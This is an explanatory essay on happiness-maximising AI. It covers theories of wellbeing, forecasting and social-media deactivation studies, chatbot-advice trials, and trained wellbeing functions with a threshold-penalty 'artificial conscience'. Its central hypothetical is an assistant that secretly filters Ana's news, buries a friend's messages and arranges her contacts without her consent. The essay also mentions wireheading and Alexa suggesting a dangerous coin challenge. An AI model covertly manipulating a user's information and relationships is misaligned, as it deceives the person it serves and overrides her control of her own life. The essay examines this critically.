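# Happiness-Maximising AI and the Promotion of Wellbeing Without Consent

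## The question and the terms it turns on

A happiness-maximising AI is an artificial intelligence system whose objective is to make people happier or, more broadly, to make their lives go better. The idea comes from utilitarianism, the moral theory that the only requirement is to bring about as much wellbeing as possible. It revives old disputes about what is good for a person and how far anyone else may go in promoting it. Writers on AI safety discuss it both as a proposal and as a hazard. The section *Happiness* in the textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* supports such systems on the grounds that people often choose badly for themselves. It also raises the worry that a powerful system might resort to wireheading, which means raising pleasure by acting directly on the brain without changing anything else in people's lives.

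Most of the disputes arise even in a much milder case. Ana uses an AI system that handles her calendar, her messages and her news. The system reliably predicts what will make her happier and acts on those predictions without telling her. It steers her towards projects that suit her and away from a manager who wears her down. It puts a draining friend's messages low in the queue so that the friendship fades, and it arranges her week so that she keeps running into two people she turns out to like very much. It filters out news stories that would upset her for a day and that she could do nothing about. After a year Ana is happier, and she attributes this to luck.

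Ana's new friends are real people who like her, and her work is real and she does it well. Nobody has touched her brain, and nobody profits from the arrangement. But she is wrong about why her life improved, and she never agreed to any of it. The case leaves open how she would react if she found out.

### Value, knowledge and permission

The case combines three questions. The question of value is whether happiness is all that is good for Ana or only part of it. The question of knowledge is whether the system can tell what will raise her happiness. The case assumes that it can, though we could not take this for granted with a real system. The question of permission is whether the system may act on what it knows without her agreement.

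Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. Hedonism, for example, is the view that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go well for the person living it. It doesn't cover what other people, or their machines, may do to Ana, so a hedonist can hold that the rearrangement was good for her and also that it was wrong to go ahead without asking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* makes the general point that a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications. Someone could have a very élitist view of the good life and still forbid all interference with people who live otherwise, and on some readings the nineteenth-century philosopher J. S. Mill came close to this position.

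Conversely, a critic can reject happiness as the goal and still accept imposing a goal on people. A critic who thinks happiness matters far less than knowledge and achievement might be willing to have the system give Ana difficult books and grim news without her asking, even if this somewhat worsened her mood.

Knowing how happy someone is also differs from knowing how much happiness matters to their good. In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues draw on the philosopher L. W. Sumner to explain that twentieth-century economists turned from happiness to preferences because they could observe choices and thought they could not observe happiness, even though happiness was what policymakers valued. A system could have the opposite problem if it predicted Ana's moods to the hour but wrongly treated mood as most of her good when it is only a small part.

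Getting from "this is good for Ana" to "the system may do it" requires a further moral premise. Act-utilitarians have one, that the right act is whichever one maximises overall wellbeing. A hedonist who is also an act-utilitarian has to approve of what the system did if nothing else would have done more good, and can object to the secrecy only by pointing to its bad effects, such as Ana's distress on discovering it. Many people who give wellbeing great weight do not accept the act-utilitarian premise. Whether something is good for Ana and whether the system may do it are logically independent questions, but in practice people's answers to one influence their answers to the other, most of all when they count running one's own life as part of wellbeing.

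### What makes a life go well

Wellbeing, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. It includes only what is good for someone in itself. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives wealth as an example of something that does not qualify, because it is valuable only as a means to something else. Something can also be good without being good for anyone. The serenity of a Vermeer is good, but not good for the painting, and a gift to charity can be morally good whether or not it is good for the donor. The system may have made Ana a worse-informed voter, which would be a complaint against it but would not by itself show that her life goes worse for her.

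Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, divided theories of wellbeing into three families: hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. This division became standard, although *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against it and proposes a broader one. The three families give different accounts of what has happened to Ana.

In the simplest version of **hedonism**, Jeremy Bentham's, the value of a pleasure depends on its intensity and duration. Mill added that some pleasures are of higher quality than others. Parfit doubted that quenching a thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy share any one feeling, and he described a variant, "preference-hedonism", that doesn't require one. In this variant, one experience is better for a person than another if she prefers it, knowing what both are like. His extreme example is Freud, who refused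 painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric.

Assuming that Ana prefers her new experiences to her old ones, she is better off on all these versions, though a follower of Mill would want to know which pleasures the system has been supplying. Parfit discusses a similar case in which someone strongly wants others not to deceive her, but they do, and she never finds out. The deception is irrelevant to a preference-hedonist because it doesn't affect the person's state of mind. A hedonist should worry about Ana finding out, but on this view the secret doesn't harm her if she never does.

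**Desire theories** hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. She must actually get it, so someone who wants to write a great novel and wrongly believes she has written one still lacks what she wanted. Parfit's Success Theory counts only desires about one's own life. Without this restriction, a person's life would improve whenever a stranger she once wished well recovered from an illness, even if she never heard of the recovery.

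Whether the system has made Ana's life better now depends on what she wants. If she strongly wants to choose her own friends, or to know who is influencing her, then the system has frustrated that desire and made her life worse in that respect, whether or not she ever learns of it. If she has never cared about such things, little offsets the gain.

How much worse depends on how one adds up desires. Suppose the system satisfies a hundred of Ana's small wants a week (a pleasant lunch, a quiet afternoon) but frustrates one large one, her wish to run her own life. A "summative" theory adds all the satisfied desires, weighted by their strength, and subtracts the frustrated ones, so on this theory Ana may well be better off. Parfit thought this way of counting led to absurd conclusions. Suppose someone injects you with an addictive drug. From then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong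 desire for another dose, and you always have one to hand. The dose is neither pleasant nor painful. You would rather not be an addict, and you go on regretting it, but never as intensely as you want each morning's injection. The total of satisfied desire rises, so the summative theory implies that the person who injected you made your life better.

Parfit's remedy is to count only "global" preferences, which are about one's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. Ana's wish to run her own life then counts, but her preferences about the lunches mostly don't. The system could still have benefited her, but only if happiness is what she most wants for her life as a whole.

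The AI's designers might reply that Ana would want all this if she understood it. Many desire theorists do idealise desires in this way, because actual desires can rest on ignorance. Bronsteen and colleagues give the example of a thirsty person who reaches for a glass of liquid soap, believing it is lemonade. But on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a desire theory must be about desires the person actually has. Giving Ana something she would want only if she knew more satisfies none of her desires, and a theorist who still calls it a benefit has adopted an objective list theory.

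Parfit is more permissive and would count the preferences Ana would have had under each alternative. But he also shows why being glad afterwards proves little. He might stay at home with *King Lear* and never regret it, but he might not have regretted going to the party either. The two evenings cannot each be better than the other, so he compares how strong his preferences would be in each case. Ana's contentment with her year is weak evidence for the same reason, since she might also have been content with the year she would have arranged for herself.

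On **objective list theories**, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's sample goods include knowledge, rational activity, the development of one's abilities and the awareness of true beauty. His sample bads include betrayal, manipulation, deception and the loss of liberty or dignity. Ana's work now develops her abilities, and she has more friendship, which list theorists often count as a good. But she has also been manipulated, and she knows less about the world than she otherwise would. A bare list doesn't assign weights to these goods and bads, so two list theorists could disagree about whether she gained overall during the year.

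A list theorist and a desire theorist can agree that the deception was bad for Ana but explain why in opposite ways. The desire theorist says it is bad because she does not want it, while the list theorist says she has reason not to want it because it is bad. This makes a practical difference if Ana learns of the deception and does not mind, since she has then lost nothing on the Success Theory but has still lost something on Parfit's list.

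Some philosophers add to the list of goods autonomy, understood as living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. The textbook AI Safety, Ethics, and Society concludes from this that one should rarely, if ever, think that imposing an experience on someone has made her life better. That does not follow if autonomy is only one good among several, because a big enough gain in the others can outweigh its loss, and Ana's gain may be big. The conclusion requires autonomy to be either very weighty or a kind of veto. The textbook notes that if autonomy and happiness filter all the other goods in this way, it becomes unclear how much of the list remains.

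Other theories are mixed. Parfit ends with one on which it is good for a person to have things like knowledge and mutual love while strongly wanting just these things. Ana does fairly well by that standard, since her friendships are genuine and she enjoys them. She does less well by Sumner's theory, which identifies wellbeing with informed and autonomous happiness, because she misunderstands how the life she is happy with works.

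When surveyed about wellbeing, people seem to draw on all three families. Bronsteen and colleagues gave participants short biographies of a painter called Richard, which varied in how happy he was, whether he had wanted to be a painter and how much he achieved. Participants rated how well his life had gone for him from 1 to 7. Each factor affected the ratings, and happiness had an especially strong effect. Happiness was again especially important in a second study that set it against the other two.

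They also describe an earlier set of experiments, by Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron in 2019, with a vignette closer to Ana's case. A man feels cheerful and satisfied only because he does not know that his family and friends despise him. Participants judged him mostly by his state of mind, although the hidden facts affected their answers more when they were asked whether he had a "good life" than whether he was "happy". They would presumably judge Ana's life even more favourably, since her friends do not despise her. But the participants were rating how well a life goes, which is the question of value, so their ratings are not evidence about whether someone else was entitled to arrange that life.

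### Feeling happy and being satisfied

Some writers use "happiness" as another word for wellbeing. In its psychological sense it means a favourable state of mind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) contains two main candidates for what that state is. One is pleasant feeling: a person is happy if her experience is on balance more pleasant than unpleasant. The other is life satisfaction, a favourable attitude towards one's life as a whole. (A third account, on which happiness is a person's overall emotional condition, has more in common with the first.)

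The two can differ. An artist may be miserable most days and still wholeheartedly affirm her life, because she cares about her work and not much about her moods. A cancer patient may become more satisfied with his life after the diagnosis because he views it with more gratitude, yet still believe that he is worse off than before. Satisfaction also depends on what a person counts as a good enough life, which her values may not determine, so someone who would settle for anything short of agony will report a high score.

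One clear attraction of satisfaction as a goal is that it appears to let Ana herself decide what matters in her life and whether she has enough of it. In her case this is partly an illusion, because the system controls much of the information she would use to decide.

Whether the system aims at satisfaction or positive feeling would also change what it does. In a worldwide Gallup study from 2010, household income had a correlation of 0.44 with people's evaluations of their lives, but only 0.17 with positive feeling. Positive feeling was more closely associated with whether people had felt respected the day before, had family and friends to count on, had learned something and had chosen how to spend their time. These correlations do not show what an intervention would achieve, but they suggest that a system aiming at satisfaction might look for a better-paid job for Ana, while one aiming at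 feeling might try to change how she spends her evenings instead. The survey recorded whether people believed they had chosen how to spend their time, and Ana believes that she has, so this finding does not give the system a reason to leave her alone altogether.

### The vocabulary of permission

Autonomy is governing one's life by one's own judgement and values. Paternalism is interfering with a person's choices, without her consent, for her own good. Consent is valid when a competent person gives it with adequate information and without being coerced or manipulated. Endorsement is a person's approval of a way of living or of a change in it, given before, during or after the change. Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, with no single value underlying them all. Legitimacy is the standing to make and carry out decisions for others. The system could lack legitimacy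 even if every decision it made for Ana was good.

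## The argument for promoting happiness on people's behalf

The case for building something like Ana's system rests on four premises:

1. A person's happiness matters greatly to how well her life goes.
2. People often choose against their own happiness.
3. An AI system could predict what will make a person happier, and bring it about, better than she can.
4. Whoever can benefit people greatly at little cost has a strong reason to do so.

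If all four are true, the people who run such a system have a strong reason to use it to make others happier. Dan Hendrycks gives an informal version of the argument in the textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. He points out that people procrastinate, overeat and drink to escape their problems, and that much of what affects their happiness is outside their control, such as whether those around them earn more than they do. He thinks AI systems could help individuals become happier, and could also work on the causes individuals can't control, because the systems are impartial and can analyse a great deal of data.

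Premise 1 is the easiest to accept, since it is much weaker than hedonism. Most people want to be happy, so a desire theorist can agree with it, and most objective lists of goods include happiness. But "happiness" has to mean the same thing throughout the argument. If premise 1 is about satisfaction with one's life and premise 3 is only about pleasant moods, the argument fails. Most of the evidence below is about mood, or mixes mood with other things.

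### Choosing against one's own happiness

The best-known evidence for premise 2 comes from research on affective forecasting, which means predicting how one will feel. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert found that people tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them. They called this the impact bias. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel, Wilson and colleagues (1998) asked assistant professors how happy they would be after being given or denied tenure, a permanent post. The professors expected that getting it would make them happier for the first five years. But at the same university, people who had recently been denied tenure were about as happy as those who had received it. The paper's explanation, immune neglect, is that people don't foresee how well they will come to terms with bad news.

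But people can exaggerate how happy something will make them and still choose correctly. A professor who overestimates how much she would enjoy tenure may still be right that she would prefer having it, in which case perfect foresight wouldn't change her choice. Premise 2 needs evidence that people rank their options in the wrong order, or give up too much for small differences between them. *Location, Location, Location* (Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert, 2003) found something closer to this among students whose university assigned them to houses by lottery. The students expected their happiness to depend heavily on which house they got, but a year later, those in the desirable houses were no happier than those in the undesirable ones. They had focused too much on things like location, which obviously differed between the houses, and too little on social life, which mattered more but differed less.

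Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that part of the impact bias comes from how researchers ask their questions. Participants who are asked "how will you feel if your candidate loses?" may predict how they will feel about the loss. Later the researchers ask them how they feel in general, when most are thinking about something else. When Levine and colleagues asked about feelings towards the event both times, people predicted the intensity of those feelings quite well. Wilson and Gilbert replied the following year, in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well*, that their critics had left out much of the contrary evidence. If Levine's group is right, people are better than the older work suggested at predicting how they will feel about an event when they are thinking about it. They may still misjudge how often they will think about it, and that has a large effect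 on how happy they are.

Some experiments avoid forecasts by changing what people do. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) studied Facebook users during the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. According to the researchers' summary for an LSE blog, they recruited 1,600 users, paid a randomly chosen group $102 to stay off Facebook and left the others to use it as usual. Both groups answered surveys before and after.

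People who stayed off Facebook spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, and their political views were less polarised. Their subjective wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations on the study's overall index, enough to move someone from the median to roughly the 54th percentile. When the four weeks ended, they wanted Facebook back, but they used it less than before and put a lower value on it.

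This looks like a case of people choosing against their own happiness, since they had been using Facebook voluntarily and felt better without it. They also valued it less after leaving, which suggests that some of them had been mistaken about what they would be giving up. But leaving Facebook also made them worse informed. Someone might use it to follow the news while knowing that it lowers her mood, trading some happiness for something else she cares about. Hendrycks's example of drinking is different again, because a heavy drinker often knows what the next day will be like, so a better forecast would not help her much.

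The gains are also small. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, ran much larger experiments before the 2020 presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered 27 per cent of the participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Participants later reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

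Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move the median user to the 52.4th percentile. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. For comparison, they cite a meta-analysis in which psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy improved wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations on average. The effect of leaving Facebook was a little over a fifth of that average.

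Even these numbers call for caution. Fewer than one per cent of the people Meta invited completed the experiment. Those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of the freed time on other apps, so the study mostly compares Facebook with them, and someone who put her phone down might gain more or less. Premise 2 still seems true in a modest form: people do some things that make them a little less happy, sometimes because they have misjudged the alternative, though how often this happens is much less clear.

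### Whether an AI system would do better

Even if people choose badly, an AI system might choose worse. Premise 3 requires the system to predict a person's happiness better than she does and to do something useful with the prediction. Researchers have trained models to estimate how pleasant a described situation would be, but most evidence about real effects on people comes from chatbots that give advice.

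*When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports two studies, with 210 participants in total, in which experts compared answers from language models with the top-voted answers on Reddit. The experts ranked the models' answers higher overall, and on effectiveness and warmth. But these rankings are opinions of the advice, and advice that impresses experts may not improve anyone's life.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, measured what happened after people talked to a chatbot. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In July 2025 they recruited 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, then spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o, then one of the most popular chatbot models.

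The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine conditions. In eight of these, the chatbot discussed a personal problem. These eight covered every combination of three settings: whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they called for specific actions or general advice, and whether the model could see the participant's personal details. In the ninth, the control, the chatbot discussed the participant's hobbies. About 95 per cent of participants came back two to three weeks later.

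Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6 per cent said they followed the advice. The hobby chatbot also gave advice, which 59.5 per cent of its users followed. Access to personal details raised the rate from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. The seriousness of the advice made little difference, and more than 60 per cent of people followed it even when the stakes were high.

Their wellbeing did not improve to match. The researchers combined ten questionnaires, on topics including depression, anxiety, sleep, work and social life, into one wellbeing score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower than people who had talked about hobbies (95 per cent interval: 0.03 to 0.15 lower). At follow-up the gap was 0.02 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. People whose chatbot had their personal details scored 0.05 points higher at follow-up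 than people whose chatbot did not, but no higher than the hobby group.

Participants who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to take suggestions and to feel better a few weeks later, whatever the suggestions are. Luettgau and colleagues did not control who followed the advice, so they can't tell whether this readiness or the advice itself explains the greater improvement.

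The trial has limits as a test of premise 3. It had no group without a chatbot, so it is unclear whether both kinds of conversation helped a little or neither did. It covered a single session with a model that is now several generations old, and it relied on participants to report whether they had followed the advice. More importantly, nobody had trained GPT-4o to raise these people's wellbeing over the following weeks. A system designed to do that, with a year of Ana's messages to learn from, might do much better. Still, the trial shows that a chatbot can have a lot of influence on what people do without making them any happier than small talk would, so evidence that people take an AI system's advice does little to support premise 3.

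Work from 2026 has not changed this picture much. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot remembered earlier conversations for one group, had a profile based on a survey for another, and had neither for a third. In all three groups, people became more willing to take the advice over the five days.

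The researchers focused more on closeness, reliance and self-disclosure than on wellbeing, but one finding bears on it indirectly. After the five days, the groups with the memory chatbot and the plain chatbot were less comfortable asking other people for advice than they had been before, while the group with the survey-based chatbot showed no such drop. If turning to friends helps keep people happy, a chatbot could give good advice and still do some harm by displacing those friends. Akbulut and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues (2025), in which letting a chatbot use past conversations had no effect on users' social and emotional health.

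The longer-term evidence is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports two surveys, about a year apart, of people who use Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters. Using the chatbots for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, and less contact with other people appeared to explain the link. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, though the researchers tried to correct for this. They also did not randomly assign people to use the service, so the link may exist because people who were becoming lonelier used it more.

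This is a serious worry with such studies. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data on social media, the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions. Ana's system would have the same problem. It might detect that she is happier in weeks when she sees a certain friend, but she may call that friend only when she already feels well. To find out, the system would have to vary her week deliberately, which would mean experimenting on her as well as arranging her life.

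### The reason to help

Premise 4 is a moral claim, and utilitarians have the most direct defence of it. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham judged actions by their tendency to increase the happiness of the people they affect, and held that a pleasure gains value when more people share it. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), reasoned that from an impartial point of view no one person's good is more important than anyone else's. He concluded that each of us is bound to care about another person's good as much as our own, unless it is smaller or we are less able to know or achieve it.

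That exception normally excuses people from a great deal. I may not know what would make a stranger happier, or be able to provide it if I did. Bentham made a similar point against legislators who wanted to make people prudent by law. He granted that people know too little about themselves, but doubted that the legislator knows more. If premise 3 is true, whoever runs Ana's system no longer has this excuse. Both philosophers' case for leaving people to manage their own happiness depends heavily on outsiders' ignorance, so it weakens as the predictions improve.

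You don't have to be a utilitarian to accept premise 4 in some form. Nearly everyone thinks there is a strong reason to spare somebody great suffering when doing so requires almost no sacrifice. People are less sure about someone like Ana, who was already doing reasonably well. Bentham and Sidgwick would give equal weight to equal gains in happiness, whoever received them, but others think we have a stronger reason to help people who are miserable than people whose lives are ordinary.

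The word "greatly" also limits what premise 4 covers. An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations, as in the larger Facebook experiment, is hardly a great benefit to any one person. Across a hundred million users it might add up to an enormous amount of happiness, but that is a strong enough reason only for those who, like utilitarians, are willing to add small gains together across people. A critic who isn't can accept premise 4 and deny that it applies to any effect measured so far.

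Much of what Hendrycks recommends on these grounds is hard to object to, such as using AI to improve healthcare, raise literacy and create more interesting jobs. He also tells of a 10-year-old girl who asked Amazon's voice assistant Alexa for a challenge. Alexa suggested plugging a charger halfway into a socket and touching a coin to the exposed prongs. A system that could estimate how its suggestions affect people's wellbeing would have rejected that one, and Amazon would not have needed the girl's consent to build it that way. But withholding a dangerous suggestion restricts only the system's own behaviour, whereas Ana's system intervenes between her and her friends.

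### From a reason to a permission

If all four premises are true and the gains for Ana are large, the people who run her system have a strong reason to make her happier. They could have the system tell her that her manager seems to be wearing her down, or offer to rearrange her week and wait for her answer. The premises give no reason to do it secretly. Asking her takes a minute, and if she says yes, she gets nearly all of the benefit. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar, a mode that users would have to switch on.

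The cases that divide people are the ones where asking would spoil things. Ana might say no. Or she might say yes and then find that her new friendships felt staged, because she knew that the system had kept putting these two people in her way. To justify going ahead in such cases, a defender of the system needs a further premise:

5. If the benefit to a person is large enough, others may provide it without her agreement.

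Premises 1 to 4 don't imply this. Someone can have a strong reason to do something without being permitted to do it. A friend who is certain that Ana should leave her job has a strong reason to get her out of it. He may nag her or send her advertisements for better jobs, but he may not send a resignation letter from her account, even if he is right about the job.

Act-utilitarians can accept premise 5 whenever nothing else would do more good. Sidgwick thought it could be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly. Among other consequentialists, Mill opposed coercing competent adults for their own good, but the contemporary philosopher Sarah Conly defends it for some choices.

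More trials would not settle the matter, because the people in them have agreed to take part. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), for instance, describes a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, an app with a chatbot that recommends exercises drawn from research on wellbeing. Flourish is much closer than GPT-4o to the kind of system that premise 3 requires, and its success would support that premise. But its users open the app themselves and know what it is for.

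The same is true of the Facebook experiments. In the larger one, Meta switched off people's accounts with their consent, paid them to stay away and let them log back in whenever they liked. Suppose Meta instead closed the accounts of everyone it expected to be happier without one, and was right about most of them. Many would still complain that the decision had been theirs to make, and telling them how much their mood had improved would not answer that complaint.

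## How happiness is measured and made into an objective

A system meant to make Ana happier needs a way to tell a better week from a worse one. Psychologists and statistical offices have measured happiness for decades, mostly by asking people how happy they are. More recently, AI researchers have trained models to estimate how pleasant a situation would be. Either measure could be the system's objective, and the choice affects what the system does to her.

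### What surveys and diaries record

The most direct way to measure feeling is to ask about it as it happens. In experience sampling, people receive phone prompts at random moments and report what they are doing and how they feel. This reduces distortion from memory, but it is tiresome and covers very little of a life. Someone who answers six prompts a day for two weeks reports on 84 moments. The textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* repeats the psychologist Paul Bloom's estimate that a seventy-year life has roughly half a billion waking moments, if the psychological present lasts about three seconds.

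Day reconstruction, which Daniel Kahneman and colleagues introduced in 2004, is less intrusive. People divide the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast or the drive to work, and rate how they felt during each. Researchers can then weight each rating by the length of the episode. *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), part of the OECD's guidance for statistical offices, recommends asking about feelings over 24 hours or less, because recall over longer periods can be biased. It also recommends separate questions about good and bad feelings, since someone can have plenty of both in one day. The answers don't determine how much joy makes up for an hour of worry, so anyone who wants a single total has to decide that for themselves.

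Life satisfaction is a person's judgement of their own life, so researchers can measure it without a diary. The standard question, in the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). The OECD advises statistical offices with room for only one question to use this one. Its three-question core module also asks how worthwhile people find the things they do, and how much pain they have felt over the past week. Questions about feeling happy or worried yesterday are in a longer optional module. By 2023, nearly 90 per cent of OECD countries were collecting data on life satisfaction.

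The WELLBY (wellbeing-adjusted life year) turns these answers into a quantity that governments can add up. The UK Treasury's 2021 guidance defines one WELLBY as a one-point change in life satisfaction, on the 0–10 scale, for one person for one year. Raising one person's satisfaction by two points for five years produces ten WELLBYs, and so does raising ten people's by one point for a year. The Treasury valued a WELLBY at about £13,000 in 2019 prices, which lets officials compare a counselling service with a road bypass. This is already close to an objective for a machine, which would estimate the WELLBYs from each option and choose the option with the most.

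### Two jobs, two rankings

Summed feeling and life satisfaction can rank the same two lives in opposite orders, even when both measurements are accurate. Suppose Ana could keep her present job or take one running a large project. In each life she rates every waking hour from −5 (extremely unpleasant) to +5 (extremely pleasant), and a typical day looks like this:

| | Present job | Project job |
|---|---|---|
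| Work | 8 hours at +1 | 11 hours at 0 |
| Friends, family and leisure | 6 hours at +3 | 3 hours at +3 |
| Chores and commuting | 2 hours at −1 | 2 hours at −2 |
| **Summed feeling for the day** | **24** | **5** |
| **Life satisfaction (0–10)** | **6** | **8** |

Ana's present job is much better by summed feeling, but the project job is two points better by life satisfaction, perhaps because she is proud of what she is building. Over five years that difference comes to ten WELLBYs, or £130,000 at the Treasury's value before discounting. A system maximising summed feeling would keep her in her present job, while one maximising WELLBYs would move her to the project job.

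Summing also requires a meaningful zero. Both of these days have 16 waking hours, so adding a point to every rating would raise both totals by 16 and leave their ranking unchanged. But suppose the project job also kept her awake for two more hours, and she spent them mildly bored. Those hours raise her total only if mild boredom is rated above zero. The problem is worse for a system whose decisions affect how long people live.

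### Training a wellbeing function

Ana can't rate every hour of every life she might lead, so a system that plans ahead needs a wellbeing function, a rule or trained model that scores how well off people are in each situation.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, trained such functions on text. Their dataset, ETHICS, includes about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios for this purpose. Online workers wrote each pair and ranked the two scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, from a typical American's point of view. In one pair, the person's mother insists on a text message during a first date in one scenario and on coming along in the other. Other workers ranked the pairs again, and the researchers discarded pairs with substantial disagreement.

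They then took language models that had already learned from a great deal of text and adjusted them to output a single number, U(s), for any scenario s. Nobody told the models what the number should be. For each pair in which people found s₁ more pleasant than s₂, training tried to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

loss = −log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a number between 0 and 1, which one can read as the model's probability that people would prefer s₁. If the model scores s₁ two points above s₂, this probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the model wrongly scores s₁ two points below s₂, the loss is 2.13. Training repeatedly adjusts the model slightly to lower the loss, so pleasant scenarios gradually score higher and unpleasant ones lower.

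To test the result, the researchers counted how often a model put new pairs in the right order. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. The best model in 2020, ALBERT-xxlarge, scored 81.9 per cent on the ordinary test and 67.4 per cent on a harder one designed to have fewer superficial clues. GPT-3, which was given only a few examples and no special training for the task, scored 73.7 and 64.8 per cent.

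In *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) did much the same with video. They gathered 26,670 clips, about 14 seconds long on average, and had nine workers compare each pair for pleasantness. They kept a pair only if at least eight of the nine agreed. The loss again depended on the difference between the two clips' scores. Their best model ordered 86.7 per cent of pairs correctly when it had first been trained to recognise human actions, and 63.4 per cent without that training. The best model put three or four clips in exactly the right order 44.6 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent for guessing.

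Language models have improved so much since 2020 that current ones would very likely beat these scores easily. But a higher score would show only that a model agrees more often with annotators about cases on which the annotators agree with one another. The trial of GPT-4o by Luettgau and colleagues is better evidence about practical use, and its results were disappointing even though GPT-4o is much more capable than the 2020 models.

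### What the scores mean

The textbook illustrates wellbeing functions with a trolley problem. A train is heading for three people, and a lever would divert it to a track where it would hit only one. One of the 2020 models, RoBERTa-large, gave these scores:

- "I pull the lever": −4.6
- "I don't pull the lever": −7.9

The textbook reads too much into the numbers when it infers that, according to this function, pulling the lever increases wellbeing. The workers had ranked scenarios by how pleasant they were for the person in them, which in a first-person scenario most naturally means the narrator. Nobody asked them to add up the wellbeing of everyone on the tracks. The model may have learned only that people feel worse about letting three strangers die than about letting one die.

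The size of the gap reflects the probability the model assigns to the order, not the size of the benefit. Applying σ to a gap of 3.3 gives a probability of about 96 per cent. A small but obvious improvement can therefore produce a bigger gap than a large but debatable one. Since the loss depends only on differences between scores, adding 100 to every score would change nothing in training. Zero therefore has no special meaning, and a negative score doesn't show that someone's life has become bad, or even worse than it was.

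Hendrycks and colleagues themselves point out some of this model's errors. "My cup is half full" scored 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" scored −1.7. Winning $100,000 scored 15.2, winning $101,000 scored 14.9, and winning $101,101 only 11.5. The death of everyone on Earth scored higher than the narrator getting into a severe car accident. Better models would presumably fix many such mistakes, but they would still learn from comparisons of single, briefly described situations. If annotators think a weekend of television sounds more pleasant than a weekend of revision, a model that matches their judgments perfectly will still not account for the effect on the exam. The textbook says that anyone designing a general wellbeing function must choose how to weigh present pain against later happiness, how much to count future people, and how much risk to accept.

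Both of these models also learned from judgements about other people's happiness. The ETHICS workers judged for a typical American, while the video workers judged which clip other workers would find more pleasant. The OECD, by contrast, tells statistical offices not to let one member of a household answer for another, because data on subjective wellbeing should come only from the person concerned. Discarding the disagreements between workers then removed many of the cases in which people's tastes differ, which are the cases where a system working for Ana in particular would need help. Mazeika and colleagues say their labels don't represent individuals or a broad range of cultures, and they discourage anyone from deploying them.

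### Maximising the score or setting a floor

One way to use a wellbeing function is to have the system take whichever action scores highest. The textbook also describes a more modest use, which it calls an artificial conscience. The system keeps its ordinary goal, whatever that is, and estimates how well each action serves it. These estimates are called Q-values. A separate wellbeing function U then scores the same actions, and any action that falls below a threshold τ has a penalty γ taken off its Q-value:

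adjusted Q = Q − γ if U < τ, and adjusted Q = Q otherwise

Suppose an assistant is trying to finish a project quickly, with τ = −4 and γ = 5. Making Ana work through the night has a Q-value of 10, but its wellbeing score of −7 is below τ, so subtracting γ reduces its value to 5. Asking her to work one extra hour has a Q-value of 8 and a wellbeing score of −2, so its value stays at 8. Giving her the afternoon off has a Q-value of 3 and a wellbeing score of 6. The assistant therefore asks for the extra hour, whereas a system maximising the wellbeing score would give her the afternoon off.

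The textbook describes the penalty both as blocking harmful actions and as making the system less inclined to take them, but discouraging an action does not always prevent it. If working through the night had a Q-value of 14, the penalty would lower it to 9 and the assistant would still choose to do so. The penalty blocks a harmful action only if it is larger than anything the system could gain by causing the harm.

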